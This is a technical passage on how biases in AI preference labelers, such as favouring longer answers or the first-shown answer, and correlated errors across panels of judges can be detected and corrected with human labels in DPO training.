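These results seem to conflict with those of Norman and colleagues, who correlated the difference in length with the verdict on ordinary MT-Bench pairs. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models. They interpret this as a sign that length bias has become much smaller, but caution that they used only one set of instructions and one measure. If the test used all 2,391 comparisons, 21 values below 0.011 are surprisingly small, because chance alone would typically produce correlations of up to about 0.02 in a judge that ignored length. Verdicts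 from the two presentation orders may have canceled out in the calculation. The measure also doesn't account for what people prefer, and if they favored the longer answers in these pairs, an accurate judge would show a positive correlation.

Editing a response to change one feature can change others too, and padding by one model may not resemble the way real responses vary in length. Such a test also doesn't measure how often the feature differs within the pairs to be labeled, and the bias only affects pairs where it does. Most importantly, editing and splitting can only test features that somebody thought of. A labeler could pass tests for length, markdown and flattery and still favor answers that begin by restating the question. These tests can therefore show that errors depend on a feature, but passing them doesn't prove that errors are random.

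### Swapping the order and repeating the label

Presenting each pair in both orders can reveal position bias, a systematic error, without trusted labels. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the share of wins for the first position differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The order mattered more on hard items. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 13% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of JudgeBench pairs when the order was switched.

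The measured position bias depends on the pairs used in the test. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Soumik found almost none in any of five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Soumik showed the judges two identical responses and allowed ties, so they could easily avoid choosing. Pairs of different responses are closer to what a labeler sees in practice.

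Swapping the order of the two responses can reveal only errors that depend on position. Labeler B prefers longer responses, so it would always choose the same one in both orders and pass the test.

Repeating a label with the responses in the same order measures stability, but stable labels can still be biased. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had both the highest repeat reliability (0.992) and the strongest position bias. They ran every judge at temperature 0, which minimizes randomness in a model's output. They cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. A developer can thus make a labeler look more reliable just by lowering the temperature.

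Whether a labeler repeats its errors also doesn't determine whether they are random or systematic in the sense that matters for training. A labeler may misjudge the same pair every time because of some accident of wording. If such accidents are unrelated to any feature that recurs across pairs, the errors are random for the purpose of training a reward model. Conversely, a systematic preference can look like noise. A labeler that picks the longer of two equally good responses 55% of the time, choosing independently each time, contradicts itself on almost half of such pairs when it labels them twice.

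Taking the majority of repeated labels makes the preference for longer responses stronger in the final labels, because the vote removes randomness that had partly hidden it. The longer response wins 59% of the time with 5 labels per pair and 84% with 101.

### Why a panel of judges doesn't settle it

Using several different judges seems more promising, because their mistakes might differ. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

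$$0.8^5 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + 10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 = 94\%.$$

If all five judges have the same blind spot and are wrong on the same fifth of the pairs, the majority is right 80% of the time, as it would be with five hundred such judges. The table applies this to the three labelers, assuming that A's flips and C's coin tosses are independent each time.

| | Labeler A, random flips | Labeler B, errs towards length | Labeler C, coin toss on close pairs |
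|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels for the same pair differ | 32% | 0% | 20% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| Correlation between two judges' errors | 0 | 1 | 0.375 |

Taking the majority vote of several labels from the same AI labeler improves accuracy only if the labeler's errors are random and it is right more often than wrong. Voting doesn't help a labeler that guesses at random between two answers, because the majority of five random guesses is no more accurate than one. If voting fails to improve accuracy, that doesn't prove the labeler is biased, since it may be guessing.

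Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges are from independence. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli computed the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between two judges' errors and converted it into a number of effective votes:

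$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

With $k = 9$ judges and $\bar\phi = 0.39$, this gives 2.18 effective votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, the panel had 1.99 effective votes, and its majority was right less often (92.7%) than the best single judge (95.5%). Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the correlation on the sentence task. Better ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independence.

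A low number of effective votes doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error either. Nine copies of labeler C would have 2.25 effective votes even without any bias. Kohli's data contain stronger evidence of shared mistakes. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Independent coin tosses on 400 items would produce fewer than one unanimous mistake. When every judge got an item wrong, about half of the confusions were wrong answers of "contradiction", although people gave that answer on only 16.5% of the items. Finding this directional bias required trusted labels.

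More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several groups of judges on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. Five small open models, each with two prompts, had an average accuracy of 63%, an error correlation of 0.18 and 3.75 effective votes, a measure that falls as judges become more redundant. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average accuracy of 92%, a correlation of 0.56 and 1.41 effective votes. A more redundant panel can still be more accurate. Combining six frontier models with five small ones gave 3.83 effective votes, but the majority of this larger group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three strongest judges.

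Part of the correlation among strong judges may come from mistakes in the reference labels. If 4% of those labels are wrong and three judges each err independently on another 4% of pairs, each judge appears 92% accurate. Their apparent errors have a correlation of 0.46, because all three usually disagree with a wrong reference label. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference labels barely changed the correlation among the small models, but wrong reference labels should matter much more for judges that make few errors themselves.

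### Using a smaller set of human labels

Ferrara and colleagues proved that a shared bias can't be distinguished from true preference using labels alone. One can check for such a bias by comparing the AI's labels with human labels on some of the same pairs. With 1,000 human labels, half favoring the longer response and half the shorter, Saito and colleagues' measure has a margin of error of about 0.05 for a labeler with a 20% error rate. With 100 labels, the margin is 0.16, so only a strong bias would be noticeable. Finding a blind spot on a rare kind of prompt requires a targeted sample, because 100 random pairs would include only a few such prompts.

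Xia and colleagues use human labels to correct the training loss directly. Let $\ell(\hat z)$ be the DPO loss of a pair with the AI labeler's choice and $\ell(z)$ the loss with the human's. Their method, DDPO, minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI-labeled}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labeled}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat z_i) - \ell(z_i)\big].$$

The first sum is ordinary DPO on the $N$ AI labels. The second uses $n$ pairs that have both AI and human labels to estimate how much the AI labels distort that loss. For example, labeler B favors the longer response 70% of the time, while people favor it 50% of the time. In a reward model whose only feature is length, the correction subtracts the difference of 20 percentage points, and the length bonus falls from 0.85 to zero. The robust losses can strengthen a bias, but this correction applies to any feature the policy can learn,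 even one nobody suspected beforehand, provided the human-labeled sample is large enough to estimate the correction.

The required sample size depends on how often the labeler and people disagree. In this example, with 100 human labels, the corrected share of wins for the longer response has a standard error of 4 points, compared with 5 points from the human labels alone. If the labeler disagreed with people on only 5% of pairs, always in favor of the longer response, the error would fall to about 2 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take five times as many of them. If the labeler disagreed at random on 40% of pairs, the error would be 6 points, so adding the AI labels would make the estimate worse. Xia and colleagues prove a bound with the same pattern, in which the part that depends on human labels shrinks with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the disagreement rate.

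The weights $w_i$ are needed when the human-labeled responses come from a different model than the AI-labeled ones. Each weight is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for one response times the same ratio for the other. The theory requires these ratios to be bounded, which is hard to satisfy for long texts. If one model gives each token just 1% more probability, the ratio for a pair of 300-token responses is almost 400. Having people label a random sample of the AI-labeled pairs avoids the problem, because every weight is then 1. The theory also assumes that the human labels follow a Bradley-Terry model the policy can represent and reflect what people really want. If annotators favor long answers out of haste, the correction preserves that bias.

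In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random and restored the correct label on a fifth of the pairs. They also ran a more realistic test in which a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, labeled the pairs and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, provided labels in place of people. Their labels matched on 62% of pairs. The table gives win rates against reference responses at a low temperature.

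| Task | Source of errors | DPO on all labels | DDPO | DPO on correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Assistant dialogue | Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Assistant dialogue | Qwen3-1.7B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO closed about 90% of the gap when labels were flipped at random and 60% with the real labeler. The result with the real labeler is the better guide to practice, but it has two limitations. Qwen3-30B both defined the correct labels and judged the results, and nobody checked whether a particular bias, such as length, had disappeared.

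Xia and colleagues didn't compare DDPO with training on the human labels alone, a simpler method that might do as well or better when disagreement rates are near 40%. Their other method, DIPO, corrects estimated preference probabilities and doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model. In a test where one language model was the labeler and another stood in for people, DIPO closed 21% of the gap at a low temperature. A version that gave the trusted labels extra weight closed 71%, which suggests that most of the improvement came from those labels.

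Trusted labels can also go out of date as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that checked answers without seeing the correct answer. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. An audit of the starting policy's responses could miss such errors, so some of the human labels should cover responses from later in training.
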